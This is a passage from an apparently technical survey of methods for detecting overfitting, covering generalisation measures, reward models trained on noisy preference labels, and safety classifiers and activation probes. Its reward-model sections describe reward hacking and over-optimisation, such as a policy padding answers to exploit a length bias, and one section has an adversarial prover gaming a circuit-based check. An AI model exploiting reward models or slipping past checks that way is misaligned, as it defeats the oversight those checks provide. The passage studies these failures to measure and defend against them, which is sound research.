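A third method did slightly better without retraining. It shifts and rotates the training images by increasing amounts and records the largest drop in accuracy from one step to the next. A smaller drop went with a smaller gap in 44 pairs. However, the regularised networks had already trained on shifted images, which probably gave them an advantage on this test whatever their gaps were. With only 16 networks, the differences between 39, 41 and 44 pairs are too small to show which method is best.

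Pavlitskaya and colleagues also tested two standard networks, LeNet and MobileNet. The networks' flipped-label slopes were about 1 on MNIST, and 0.65 and 0.33 respectively on CIFAR-10. This fits the generalisation gaps the researchers report for LeNet, which were 0.6 points on MNIST and 43 on CIFAR-10. But the two datasets differ so much in difficulty that this is an easy case for the test.

### Looking for signals that single out examples

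All these slopes require retraining. Several other methods also avoid held-out labels but use only one trained model or training run, as the random-label prediction heads do.

Chatterjee and Mishchenko designed counterfactual simulation for Arthur, who has Merlin's model and the training data but not the learner. The method converts the model into a logic circuit, in which every signal is 0 or 1, and runs all the training examples through it to find rare values, which a signal takes for at most l training examples. In a circuit for a lookup table, for instance, one signal might be 1 only for the first training email. The method then runs each example again, flips any rare values as they occur, and measures how far training accuracy falls. For a lookup table with l = 1, it falls to chance because the circuit can no longer recognise any example.

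They applied this to their three MNIST networks with l = 64. Accuracy fell by about 45 points for the network trained on permuted labels, 20 points for the one trained for 100 passes on true labels, and 1.4 points for the one trained for two passes. Their generalisation gaps followed the same order, at about 82 points, 1.7 points and almost nothing. But the drops were far out of proportion to the gaps, since a 20-point drop went with a gap of less than two points. The 100-pass network was the most accurate of the three on validation images, so picking the model with the smallest drop would have given a slightly less accurate one.

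The method also fails when comparing different kinds of models. A random forest trained on permuted labels did no better than chance on new images, yet it lost accuracy more slowly than the two-pass neural network. Even for a single network, the result changed when Chatterjee and Mishchenko built the circuit's multipliers differently, although the circuit still computed the same function. Merlin could exploit this by arranging a lookup table as a tree that splits the examples about evenly at every branch. Few signals would then have rare values, and the table would pass. Arthur can therefore use the method to compare similar models from a contractor he trusts, but not to check Merlin's models.

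### Stopping when the gradient looks like noise

Mahsereci, Balles and colleagues (2017), in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*, use the gradients that training already computes. For each weight, every training example gives a gradient, which indicates how changing the weight would affect the loss on that example. Training follows the average. If the true average over all possible data were zero, the average over M training examples would still differ from zero by chance, with a variance of s²/M, where s² is the variance between examples. Their rule stops training when

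1 − (M/D) Σₖ gₖ²/sₖ² > 0,

where D is the number of weights, gₖ is the average gradient for weight k, and sₖ² is its variance. In other words, training stops when the squared gradients are, on average, smaller than chance alone would produce.

Suppose there are 200 training examples and one weight's gradients have a standard deviation of 0.5. Chance alone would give their average a standard deviation of about 0.035. An average gradient of 0.1 would add 200 × 0.1²/0.5² = 8 to the sum, which favours continuing. An average of 0.02 would add only 0.32, which favours stopping.

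The rule was most useful on a small dataset. Mahsereci and colleagues trained a classifier of breast-cancer cells on 200 cases and compared it with a run that held out 60 of them for validation. The validation loss fell throughout, so it never triggered a stop. The gradient rule stopped training a little early, but the classifier already had a lower test loss than the comparison run reached at any point, because it had trained on all 200 cases. On MNIST, the comparison run had 10,000 validation images. The rule did as well or better there in three runs with small batches, and slightly worse in one that used the whole training set for each update.

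This evidence comes from a handful of runs, and the calculation treats the training examples as fresh draws, an assumption that becomes less accurate as the network fits them. The rule also gives only a stopping point, not an estimate of the gap, but it could still serve as the stopping rule for a randomised-label test.

### Correlation traps in the weights

Some developers have only a model's weights, because companies often release models without the training data. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, propose a test for this case. It shuffles the weights instead of the labels. A layer's weights form a table W with N rows and M columns. The test shuffles all the entries of W and calculates the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, which measure how strongly the table stretches inputs in different directions. For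 well-behaved random entries with variance σ², theory predicts that almost all the eigenvalues of a large table lie below

σ²(1 + √(M/N))².

A correlation trap is an eigenvalue well above this edge. Shuffling destroys the arrangement of the weights, so a trap must come from their values, for example from a few very large weights. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) had already used such traps to look for overfitting late in training.

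Prakash and Martin trained three small networks until long after grokking, the delayed rise in test accuracy. Test accuracy eventually fell, while training accuracy stayed at or near 100%. The table gives their results for a transformer trained on modular addition.

| Stage | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Average traps per weight table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before grokking | 100% | 40% | 0 |
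| After grokking | 100% | 97% | 0 |
| Late decline | 100% | 68% | 4.9 |

Traps appeared only during the late decline in test accuracy. Before grokking, the generalisation gap averaged 60 points but the network had no traps, so the method misses the plain memorisation that randomised-label tests detect. Prakash and Martin say that traps are not simply a sign of memorisation, and they do not claim that every kind of overfitting produces them. In a perceptron trained on 1,000 MNIST images, weight decay reduced both the number of traps and the late fall in test accuracy, which supports a link between the two.

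They also found many traps in OpenAI's open-weight language models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They suggest that large models may be overfitting, but the evidence is weak because they did not measure any loss of performance in those models. Traps can also be harmless. To sort harmful traps from harmless ones, they replace each trap with a random vector and check how much the model's outputs change on random inputs. They define a trap as harmful if replacing it changes test accuracy in either direction, so removing a trap they count as harmful can make the model worse.

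### Comparisons across thousands of networks

Most of these methods have only been tried on a few networks, often by the people who proposed them. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested about 40 measures on a much larger scale. They chose three values for each of seven settings, such as depth, learning rate and dropout, and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 2,187 combinations. They trained every network to about the same training loss, because otherwise the loss alone could have predicted the gap. Including repeats and a second dataset, they trained more than 10,000 networks.

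Each measure's score was its rank correlation with the generalisation gap, which is 1 if the measure ranks the networks exactly by gap, 0 if it does no better than chance, and −1 if it reverses the ranking.

| Measure | Rank correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| Sharpness (how little the weights must change to raise training error to 10%) | 0.48 |
| Path norm (combines the weights along every route through the network) | 0.37 |
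| Number of parameters | −0.18 |
| VC dimension | −0.25 |
| Spectral bound (based on how much each layer can stretch its input) | −0.54 |

The best of these measures orders about 74% of pairs correctly. The flipped-label slope ordered 41 of 56 pairs correctly, or 73%, but the comparison was easier because some of the 16 networks had nine times as much training data as others. In the larger study, all the networks for a given dataset trained on the same images, so their generalisation gaps differed only because of their settings.

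Jiang and colleagues show that a measure can appear to predict the gap when it only reflects a setting that affects the gap. A measure that ranked networks by depth, and ordered networks of equal depth at random, would have a rank correlation of 0.36. Its average would fall to 0.11 if each comparison changed only one setting. The 16-network study may have this problem because its regularisation package changed many settings at once. Jiang and colleagues also warn against judging measures on networks trained with different shares of random labels, because they consider such networks unrepresentative. The largest drop in the counterfactual simulations came from one such network.

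A measure's average performance can hide conditions in which it fails completely. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures derived from the same study and found that each always predicted the wrong direction of change under at least one set of conditions.

A public competition the same year produced similarly uneven results. Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, describe its eight tasks, each with a set of trained networks and their training data. Entrants submitted code that gave each network a number, meant to be larger for networks with larger gaps. The score measured how much information the numbers gave about the ranking of the gaps beyond what settings such as depth provided. One entry, *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks* (2020), reports that different measures worked best on different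 tasks.

A later method, from *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021), trains an image generator on the training set, then measures each network's accuracy on the generated images. It beat the top three teams by a wide margin on tasks that used CIFAR-10 or VGG-like networks. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) considers this kind of method useful in practice but notes that it does not connect good generalisation to any property of the network.

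Zhang and Louis (2025) argue in *Position* that many measures are fragile: they change greatly when the network's performance hardly does. They trained a ResNet on pictures of clothing with two common optimisers at the same learning rate. The path norm was around 100,000 with one and 0.1 with the other, although the test error was similar. Some measures that combine sharpness with the size of the weights were steadier, but they barely changed when labels were wrong and had nearly the same values for MNIST and CIFAR-10.

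Zhang and Louis prefer a measure based on the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training labels. This measure rises smoothly as the share of wrong labels increases, and it ranks datasets correctly by difficulty. However, it does not depend on the optimiser or learning rate, so it cannot show whether one training method overfits more than another. A randomised-label test can respond to both the labels and the training method, but these large comparisons do not show how well it would do, because they cover measures calculated from a single trained network. The competition could not have included it fairly, since the organisers hid the optimiser and removed the dropout layers, which are both part of the learner. Adding one flip rate to the main 2019 experiment would have meant training another 2,187 networks.

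## Reward models trained on noisy preferences

Most of the networks in those comparisons were trained on accurate labels, which reward models rarely have. A reward model scores a language model's responses. Developers train it on preference pairs, each with two responses to one prompt and a label showing which one a person or another AI preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train a second model, the policy, to write responses that get high scores. If the reward model has memorised the annotators' mistakes, those mistakes may also affect what the policy learns.

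### Flipping a label by swapping two responses

Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, start from the standard Bradley–Terry model. If a reward model gives two responses the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers the first is

σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The training loss for a pair is −log σ(r_c − r_r), where r_c is the score of the chosen response and r_r the score of the rejected one. With scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the predicted probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20.

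Only the order of the two responses records the annotator's choice, so a tester flips a label by swapping the chosen and rejected responses. In the example, the swap raises the loss from 0.20 to 1.70. The increase always equals the original difference between the scores, here 1.5. Each pair pushes the scores apart with a strength equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, so the swap also raises this strength, from 0.18 to 0.82. Wrong labels can therefore come to dominate late in training.

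Training accuracy is the share of pairs in which the recorded choice gets the higher score. A model that ignores the responses gives both the same score and can do no better than chance, so the problem of one dominant class does not arise. If the data file always lists the chosen response first, every label is the same and permuting the labels changes nothing, so the tester has to randomly swap responses within pairs instead.

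Flipping can also create labels that no reward model could fit. Some datasets rank three responses to a prompt and turn the ranking into three pairs. If the tester flips each pair with probability η, the three pairs form a cycle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) with probability η(1 − η), or 16% at η = 0.2. No set of scores can fit more than two of the three pairs in a cycle, so at this flip rate even a model that memorised perfectly would reach only about 95% training accuracy. Keeping only one pair per prompt avoids this problem.

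### How noisy preference labels are

Disagreement between annotators is one sign of noise. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported about 73% agreement among its annotators. *Training a helpful and harmless assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) found about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers who labelled the HH-RLHF dataset.

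Converting these agreement rates into a natural noise rate ρ requires assumptions about how annotators make errors. If two annotators each independently choose the worse response with probability ρ, they agree with probability 1 − 2ρ(1 − ρ). Agreement of 73% then implies a ρ of about 0.16, and 63% implies about 0.25. But if the researchers were always right, 63% agreement would mean that the crowdworkers were wrong 37% of the time. Annotators who share a mistaken preference can also agree and still be wrong.

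*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses Cleanlab, a program that flags labels as suspicious when they conflict with a classifier's predictions.

| Dataset | Samples | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1.44% |
| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | 355,456 | 47.77% |

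The classifier may be wrong, so a flagged label may still be correct. If every flagged label in SHP were wrong, only 52% of the dataset's labels would be correct, barely better than chance.

Data preparation probably explains part of the difference between datasets. Pan and colleagues study reward models that learn from one response at a time, and the samples in HH-RLHF appear to be single responses rather than pairs. In HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, each response has its own rating, but HH-RLHF and SHP record comparisons, so a response's label depends on what it was compared with. An excellent response that lost to a better one would be labelled bad, and a poor response that beat a worse one would be labelled good. A classifier given one response at a time could flag both labels even though the annotators were right.

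The 38.97% figure counts flagged samples, not flagged pairs. If each pair supplied two samples, the share of pairs with at least one flag could be from 39% to 78%.

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites earlier estimates that 25% to 30% of HH-RLHF's labels are noisy. A natural noise rate of 0.3 is therefore a reasonable, though far from certain, working value for similar datasets.

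### Disagreement is not the same as error

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses two comparisons to illustrate the difference between annotator mistakes and reasonable disagreement. In the first, a user wants to move an appointment to 10 a.m., and one response changes the time to 2 p.m. An annotator who prefers that response has almost certainly made a mistake. In the second, one response offers practical help and the other offers reassurance, and annotators could reasonably prefer either.

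Im and Li model mistakes by flipping each label with the same probability. They model uncertain preferences by having an annotator choose the better response with probability σ(Δ/ω), where Δ is the difference in true reward and ω sets the level of uncertainty. With ω = 1, annotators choose the worse response 12% of the time when Δ is 2, and 45% of the time when Δ is 0.2.

If 60% of annotators prefer practical help and 40% prefer reassurance, the ideal reward model gives practical help a probability of 0.6, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.4. A reward model that memorises a single annotator's choice makes the difference as large as it can, in favour of whichever response that annotator chose. Removing the minority's labels as noise would also distort the result, because the model would learn that everybody prefers practical help.

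Labelling errors and minority preferences both lower the noise ceiling in a randomised-label test. In this example, a model that always favours the more popular response matches only 60% of the labels, even though nobody made a mistake. The ρ in the formula is therefore the share of labels that go against the more common preference, and only some of these are errors. ρ can vary between pairs, but the ceiling depends only on its average as long as the tester chooses the flips at random.

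### Experiments that flip preference labels

Several recent studies deliberately flip preference labels to find out which training methods tolerate noise best. They evaluate the methods on test data, mostly by measuring how much performance each method keeps.

Duan and colleagues propose a Bayesian non-negative reward model (BNRM), which represents each response as non-negative factors, most of them close to zero, and scores it by their weighted sum. They trained it and an ordinary Bradley–Terry model for two passes over 40,000 pairs, starting from two small Google language models and using LoRA adapters. The table shows accuracy on 8,000 held-out pairs.

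| Starting model | Method | No added flips | 25% of training pairs flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Bradley–Terry | 68.8% | 66.0% |
| Gemma 2B | BNRM | 74.2% | 71.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Bradley–Terry | 74.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | BNRM | 77.2% | 74.6% |

BNRM was more accurate than the ordinary Bradley–Terry model with and without flips, but the flips lowered its accuracy almost as much. With Gemma 2B, for example, BNRM lost 2.4 points and Bradley–Terry lost 2.8. Most of BNRM's advantage on these pairs therefore has little to do with the added noise. In other experiments, with 10% to 40% of the pairs flipped, BNRM had larger advantages on some outside benchmarks.

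The other two methods use optimal transport, which matches one set of points to another so that the total difference between matched points is as small as possible. SelectiveRM, from the first paper by Pan and colleagues, matches the labelled responses to the model's predictions. The difference is larger when the responses differ in meaning or the prediction differs from the label. SelectiveRM can leave some responses unmatched, so it tends to drop those whose labels conflict with the labels of similar responses. Cleanlab's estimate of the noise rate determines how many it drops.

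CleanRM instead uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate how likely each of the other labels is to be wrong, then corrects the loss. If labels are wrong with probability 0.2 in both directions, the corrected loss is 1.33 times the loss for the recorded label minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite one. Averaged over possible mistakes, the corrected loss equals the loss on the correct label. The weights are 0.8 and 0.2 divided by 1 − 2 × 0.2, so they grow quickly as the noise rate approaches one half.

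Both papers trained small networks on features from an existing reward model to predict whether a response was good or bad. Training ran for up to 600 passes, with early stopping. The SelectiveRM experiments flipped 20% of the labels at random. Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM with flip rates that varied between responses, and kept 5% of the training labels clean. The table shows r² on unaltered test labels.

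| Dataset | Ordinary training, 20% flipped | SelectiveRM, 20% flipped | Ordinary training, varying flip rates | CleanRM, varying flip rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.087 | 0.308 | −0.187 | 0.343 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.395 | 0.461 | 0.383 | 0.483 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.642 | 0.772 | 0.652 | 0.803 |

(A negative r² means that predicting the average label for every response would have been more accurate.)

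Both papers interpret the poor results of ordinary training as a sign that the model memorised the noise. The test scores cannot establish this, because noise can lower them without any memorisation. Suppose 20% of the training labels are wrong, and a model learns the correct rule without memorising any of the mistakes. Its best prediction is a probability of 0.8 for a good response and 0.2 for a bad one. It classifies every response correctly, but its average error against the clean labels is 0.2. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the average error was 0.27 for ordinary training and 0.07 for SelectiveRM. Much of that difference could be because the ordinarily trained model correctly learned how unreliable the labels were.

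The features may also have reduced the effect of the flipped labels. If the existing reward model had already trained on some of the same data, its features could reflect the original labels.

Im and Li trained Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), a response's score depends on how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the starting model was. The training questions were about behaviours such as a wish to remove safety precautions. Im and Li raised the flip rate from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.05, trained for two passes, and averaged the test accuracy over ten runs.

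Accuracy stayed steady up to higher flip rates for a behaviour where the model's internal features clearly separated the two kinds of answer. For a behaviour with less separation, accuracy soon began to fall almost linearly as the flip rate rose. This matches the paper's theory, which predicts that with enough well-separated data, the error stays small for flip rates up to one half minus a term of order √(log n / n), where n is the number of examples. The theory covers only a limited number of training steps, so it does not describe a model that has trained long enough to memorise its labels.

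These experiments measure robustness, or how well a method learns the true preferences from bad labels, whereas a detection test measures how many of the bad labels a particular learner reproduces. The same runs could measure both if the researchers also recorded training accuracy. Im and Li's eleven flip rates would then give a full accuracy–noise curve without further training.

### The expected slope when 30% of labels are wrong

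With ρ = 0.3, the formula for the noise ceiling gives

1 − (0.3 + η − 0.6η) = 0.7 − 0.4η.

An ideal reward model therefore has a slope of 0.4. A tester who assumed clean labels would expect 1 and might conclude that the model had memorised 60% of the flips.

| Flip rate η | Memorises nothing | Memorises half the wrong labels | Memorises everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 85% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 83% | 100% |
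| 0.2 | 62% | 81% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 79% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 54% | 77% | 100% |

The slopes of the three learners are 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so their range is less than half as wide as with clean labels. The mutation score separates the learners less well, with the ideal model scoring 0.70 and the pure memoriser 0.68 at the usual flip rate of 0.2. Raising the flip rate to 0.3 widens the difference to 12 points, but it leaves only 58% of the training labels correct, and a learner that could find the pattern in the original data may then fail to find it.

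A better test uses one flip rate and scores the flipped and unflipped pairs separately. If a reward model reproduces 76% of the unflipped labels and 44% of the flipped ones, the earlier formula gives a memorised share of 0.76 + 0.44 − 1 = 0.20 and a natural noise rate of 0.24/0.80 = 0.30.

Developers usually have held-out preference pairs and can measure the generalisation gap directly. But those pairs are as noisy as the training set. If 30% of labels are flipped (ρ = 0.3), a true five-point difference in accuracy between two models shrinks to two points on the held-out set. With 500 held-out pairs, the standard deviation of each measured accuracy is also about two points. A randomised-label test uses every pair, so it could add useful evidence when the dataset is small.

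### Running the test

The procedure would have five steps:

1. Choose 20% of the pairs at random, swap the responses in each, and keep a record of which pairs changed.
2. Start from the same weights as the real reward model did, and train with the same settings and stopping rule.
3. When training is over, score every training pair again with the finished model.
4. Calculate the memorised share from the flipped and unflipped pairs.
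5. Repeat with a new random choice of pairs and a new training order.

The second step normally starts from a pretrained language model. It should not start from a reward model already trained on the original pairs, because that model could have memorised their labels and so seem robust to the flips.

The third step matters because the accuracy that software reports during training can be misleading. In the first pass, the model usually scores each batch of pairs before learning from them, so the reported accuracy is for new pairs and does not measure memorisation.

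The number of passes through the training data varies widely between reward models. Duan and colleagues trained for one or two passes, while the small networks in the SelectiveRM and CleanRM experiments could train for up to 600. A tester can save the model after each pass and see when it starts to reproduce the flipped labels. However, if the learning rate falls during training, a model saved after the first of three passes differs from one trained for a single pass, because its learning rate is still high at that point.

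The test should also train the same weights as the real training does. Suppose a developer freezes a language model that produces 4,096 features per response, and trains only a linear layer on top. The difference between two scores is a weighted sum of 4,096 feature differences, so the layer can fit any labelling of up to 4,096 pairs if they are linearly independent, but it cannot fit every labelling of 40,000. With the same number of features, the small network in the SelectiveRM experiments, which has layers of 256 and 64 units, would have about a million weights. That is probably enough to memorise all of UltraFeedback's 97,816 yes-or-no labels, which contain at most one bit each. Full fine-tuning and LoRA adapters usually have far more capacity. A good result for a linear layer is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if the developer fine-tuned the whole model on the same pairs.

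The test needs more repeats on smaller datasets. In the example above, sampling error in the memorised share is about 0.6 percentage points with 40,000 pairs. With 1,000 pairs, only 200 are flipped, and the error is nearly four points. Training also varies from run to run, so a tester would want at least three runs even with a large dataset.

Duan and colleagues report that training an ordinary reward model on 80,000 pairs took 3.9 hours with a 2-billion-parameter model and 11.7 hours with an 8-billion-parameter one. Three runs at one flip rate would take about 12 and 35 hours, respectively. A curve covering the original labels and two flip rates, with three runs at each, would take about 35 and 105 hours. If the language model is frozen, the tester can calculate the features once and reuse them, so each further run takes very little time.

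### Biases that annotators share

A bias that most annotators share is a systematic labelling mistake, so a randomised-label test cannot detect it. Suppose annotators choose the longer response in 70% of pairs, and a reward model learns only to prefer longer responses. Its training accuracy is 70% on the original labels and 62% when the tester flips a fifth of them. An ideal model with ρ = 0.3 would have the same accuracies, so this reward model would look ideal too. Held-out pairs from the same annotators would not reveal the problem either.

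Finding such a bias requires pairs in which the shared preference favours the wrong answer. Duan and colleagues used the hard part of a benchmark called RM-Bench, where the worse response is deliberately longer and better formatted. Their ordinary Bradley–Terry model chose the better response in 76.4% of the benchmark's easy pairs but only 33.6% of the hard ones, below the 50% expected from guessing. The correlation between length and score was 0.49 on the hard pairs.

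With BNRM, the correlation fell to 0.12, but reported accuracy on the hard pairs rose by only 2.7 points and stayed well below 50%. The model may have relied less on length but still chosen wrongly because of formatting, or something else that the better-looking responses had in common.

### Over-optimisation is not overfitting

Even a reward model with no generalisation gap may become inaccurate as the policy trains, because the policy's responses move away from those the reward model learned from. This can lead to over-optimisation, in which further training keeps raising the policy's reward but makes its responses worse.

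Gao, Schulman and Hilton first measured the effects of over-optimising against a reward model systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model as the gold standard in place of human judgement, and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. When they optimised against a smaller model, its score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Human labelling mistakes could not have caused the fall, because no humans labelled the preference pairs.

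A policy can exploit a reward model even if the model has not memorised its training pairs. Suppose annotators compared responses of 100 to 400 words and generally preferred the longer ones because they were more complete. A reward model with a single weight, for length, could learn this pattern but would have almost no capacity to memorise pairs. A policy could then keep raising its score by writing longer answers, including 3,000-word answers that nobody wants to read. The reward model would still do well on a randomised-label test and on held-out pairs.

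Even when a reward model's errors are random, selecting responses with high scores favours those whose scores are too high. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the response's true quality plus an unrelated error, and both vary with a standard deviation of 1. The best of 405 responses has an average score of about 4.2. Half of this is quality and half is error, although the average error over all the responses is zero. Quality still improves with N in this case, but only half as much as the score does. Quality can fall as N grows if the errors are much larger for unusual responses.

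Duan and colleagues ran a test of this kind with 1,000 prompts and up to 405 responses to each. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model gave its chosen responses higher scores than any other reward model in the comparison gave its own. A separate gold reward model scored the Bradley–Terry model's choices lowest and BNRM's highest, which is evidence that BNRM is harder to exploit. However, the gold model was also trained on Unified-Feedback, the source of the other models' training pairs. If the annotators behind that dataset preferred long answers, the gold model could have learned the same preference, and the comparison would not detect any exploitation of length.

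Memorised noise may still make over-optimisation worse. In the SelectiveRM paper, Pan and colleagues trained policies with reward models that had been trained on noisy labels. On one set of prompts designed to elicit toxic content, a Qwen2.5-7B policy gave safe responses 21.7% of the time after ordinary reward-model training and 26.8% with SelectiveRM. They attribute the difference to the ordinary reward model overfitting noise, which the policy then exploited. But they trained each policy for only 20 steps, to prevent over-optimisation. A less accurate reward model could also produce less safe responses without any exploitation. A clearer experiment would use reward models with equal held-out accuracy but different memorised shares, train a policy against each for much longer, and compare how soon human ratings began to fall.

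## Safety classifiers and activation probes

A safety classifier makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to block a request for help with a weapon. Most are either language models fine-tuned to label text as harmful or harmless, or probes, which read the activations of the model already answering the user. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested both kinds on a fixed set of attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations, resisted the attempts about as well as fine-tuned classifiers and used several orders of magnitude less compute than even a small separate classifier.

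Fine-tuned safety classifiers and linear activation probes can both overfit. A fine-tuned classifier has far more weights than it needs to memorise its training labels. A linear probe may have only a few thousand weights, but it often trains on only a few thousand examples.

### Disputed labels

Safety labels are often disputed. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, had people relabel 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a public collection for training and testing safety classifiers. The new labels matched the old ones for only 72% of the prompts. Where several people labelled the same prompt, their kappa was 0.55 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement). However, Ferrao and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that were hard for other classifiers, so the error rate across the whole collection is probably well below 28%. Developers may still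 train on the original labels, as *GLiGuard* (2026) did with the collection's training set.

High raw agreement between annotators can overstate how reliable their labels are. *ToxicChat* (2023), a set of about 10,000 real messages to a chatbot, reports 96.11% agreement between annotators, who marked 7.22% of the messages as toxic. Two people who each marked 7.22% at random would agree on 86.6% of the messages, so the reported agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.71.

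Many disagreements between annotators are about what the label means. *CourtGuard* (2026) audited ToxicChat and attributes most of the labels it changed to differing objectives, such as whether to judge the user's intent or the chatbot's response, and to the messiness of real conversations. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), one annotator marked 161 prompt-response pairs as harmful and another marked 103, mostly because they treated safe answers to malicious prompts differently. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found the same confusion among language models used as annotators, along with vague policies and differing values about sexual content. A classifier can learn one annotator's interpretation of the label as a rule, and a randomised-label test will not detect this, just as it does not detect biases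 that preference annotators share.

Labels for deception are even less reliable. In *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), four language models judged whether the same 600 responses were deceptive. The kappa between pairs of judges ranged from 0.39 to 0.80, and there was no correct set of labels to compare their judgments with.

### When only 2% of examples are harmful

The share of harmful examples varies widely between datasets. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) uses one test set with 65% harmful prompts and another, from ToxicChat, with 13%. *TWGuard* (2026) trained on Taiwanese data that was 7.2% unsafe. The share can be even lower in live use. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026), on detecting attacks against AI services, describes traffic that is more than 98% benign.

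Suppose 200 of 10,000 training prompts are harmful and the tester flips 20% of the labels in each class. A classifier that always answers "harmless" then has a slope of 0.96 and a mutation score of 0.98, so it looks almost perfect.

Balanced accuracy solves this problem. The tester calculates accuracy separately for the prompts that were originally harmful and those that were originally harmless, then averages the two. (Balanced error is 1 minus this.)

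| Classifier | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, flipped labels | Balanced accuracy, original labels | Balanced accuracy, flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the rule, ignores the flips | 100% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Memorises every label | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always answers "harmless" | 98% | 78.8% | 50% | 50% |

Using balanced accuracy in the formula gives the three mutation scores as 1.00, 0.68 and 0.50, the same as for two equally common classes. The tester has to group the prompts by their original labels. If they were grouped by their flipped labels, the classifier that found the rule would have a balanced accuracy of only about 54%.

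Flipping the labels of an equal share of each class also mislabels 1,960 harmless prompts as harmful and leaves only 160 harmful prompts correctly labelled, so 92% of the "harmful" labels are wrong. A classifier might fail to learn from this dataset even if it learned well from the original.

A gentler version flips the labels of equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, here 40 of each, to keep the class sizes the same. The tester then compares unflipped and flipped prompts as before, but within each original class. The difference between the two groups in how often the classifier predicts the original label is 0 if the classifier ignores the flips or always answers "harmless". With 40 flipped prompts in a class, the standard deviation of this estimate can be eight percentage points, so the tester should average about ten runs with different flips.

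The tester should keep any class weights used in the real training, because they affect memorisation. If each example labelled "harmful" counts 49 times as much as a harmless one, to make up for its rarity, a harmless prompt mislabelled "harmful" gets that extra weight too. *Inference-Layer Security* warns that aggressive weighting leads a model to memorise mislabelled examples of rare attacks, so it uses milder weights. If annotators wrongly mark only 1% of the 9,800 harmless prompts as harmful, that adds 98 false examples to the 200 real ones.

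Balanced accuracy suits this test but is a poor guide to whether a classifier is ready for use. If 200 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, a classifier that catches 95% of the harmful prompts and clears 95% of the harmless ones would flag 190 harmful prompts and 490 harmless ones, so only 28% of its alarms would be correct. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that monitor other models, therefore calculates the share of correct alarms at a realistic rate of harm.

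### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

For a linear probe, a theorem gives the answer to the randomised-label test in advance. Suppose that a probe reads d numbers per prompt and predicts "harmful" when their weighted sum is above zero. Geometrically, this is a flat boundary through the origin. The n prompts must be in general position, which means that any d or fewer of their activation vectors are linearly independent. The number of labellings that some choice of weights fits perfectly is then

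C(n, d) = 2 × [the sum of (n − 1 choose i) for i from 0 to d − 1].

People usually name this result after Thomas Cover, who applied it to linear classifiers in 1965. In *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere* (1967), Cover and Efron credit the underlying geometry to the nineteenth-century mathematician Ludwig Schläfli.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. Take any labelling of the first n points that a boundary can fit. If one of the boundaries that fit it passes exactly through the new point, tilting that boundary slightly either way gives the new point either label, so one labelling becomes two. Otherwise the new point can have only one label. Forcing a boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so the number of labellings that double is C(n, d − 1), and

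C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1).

When n is at most d, the sum in the formula includes every binomial coefficient, so the total is 2ⁿ, the number of possible labellings. When n = 2d, the sum includes exactly half of the coefficients by symmetry, so a boundary can fit half of all labellings. In two dimensions, for example, a line through the origin can fit all 4 labellings of two points, 6 of the 8 labellings of three points, and 8 of the 16 labellings of four.

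Suppose a developer trains a probe on activations of dimension d = 4,096, using 3,000 labelled prompts. Because there are fewer prompts than dimensions, the probe can fit any labelling perfectly, including a random one. A training accuracy of 100% is therefore no evidence that the activations contain information about harm, and a permutation test on training accuracy would give a p-value of 1.

Using more prompts makes random labels harder to fit, but only beyond a fairly sharp limit. By Orhan's approximation, the probe could fit about 98% of random labellings of 8,000 prompts, half of those of 8,192, and only about 1% of those of 8,400. Probes that read several layers have a much higher limit. A probe that reads 40 layers of 4,096 numbers each has 163,840 weights and could fit any labelling of that many prompts in general position.

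### What regularisation changes

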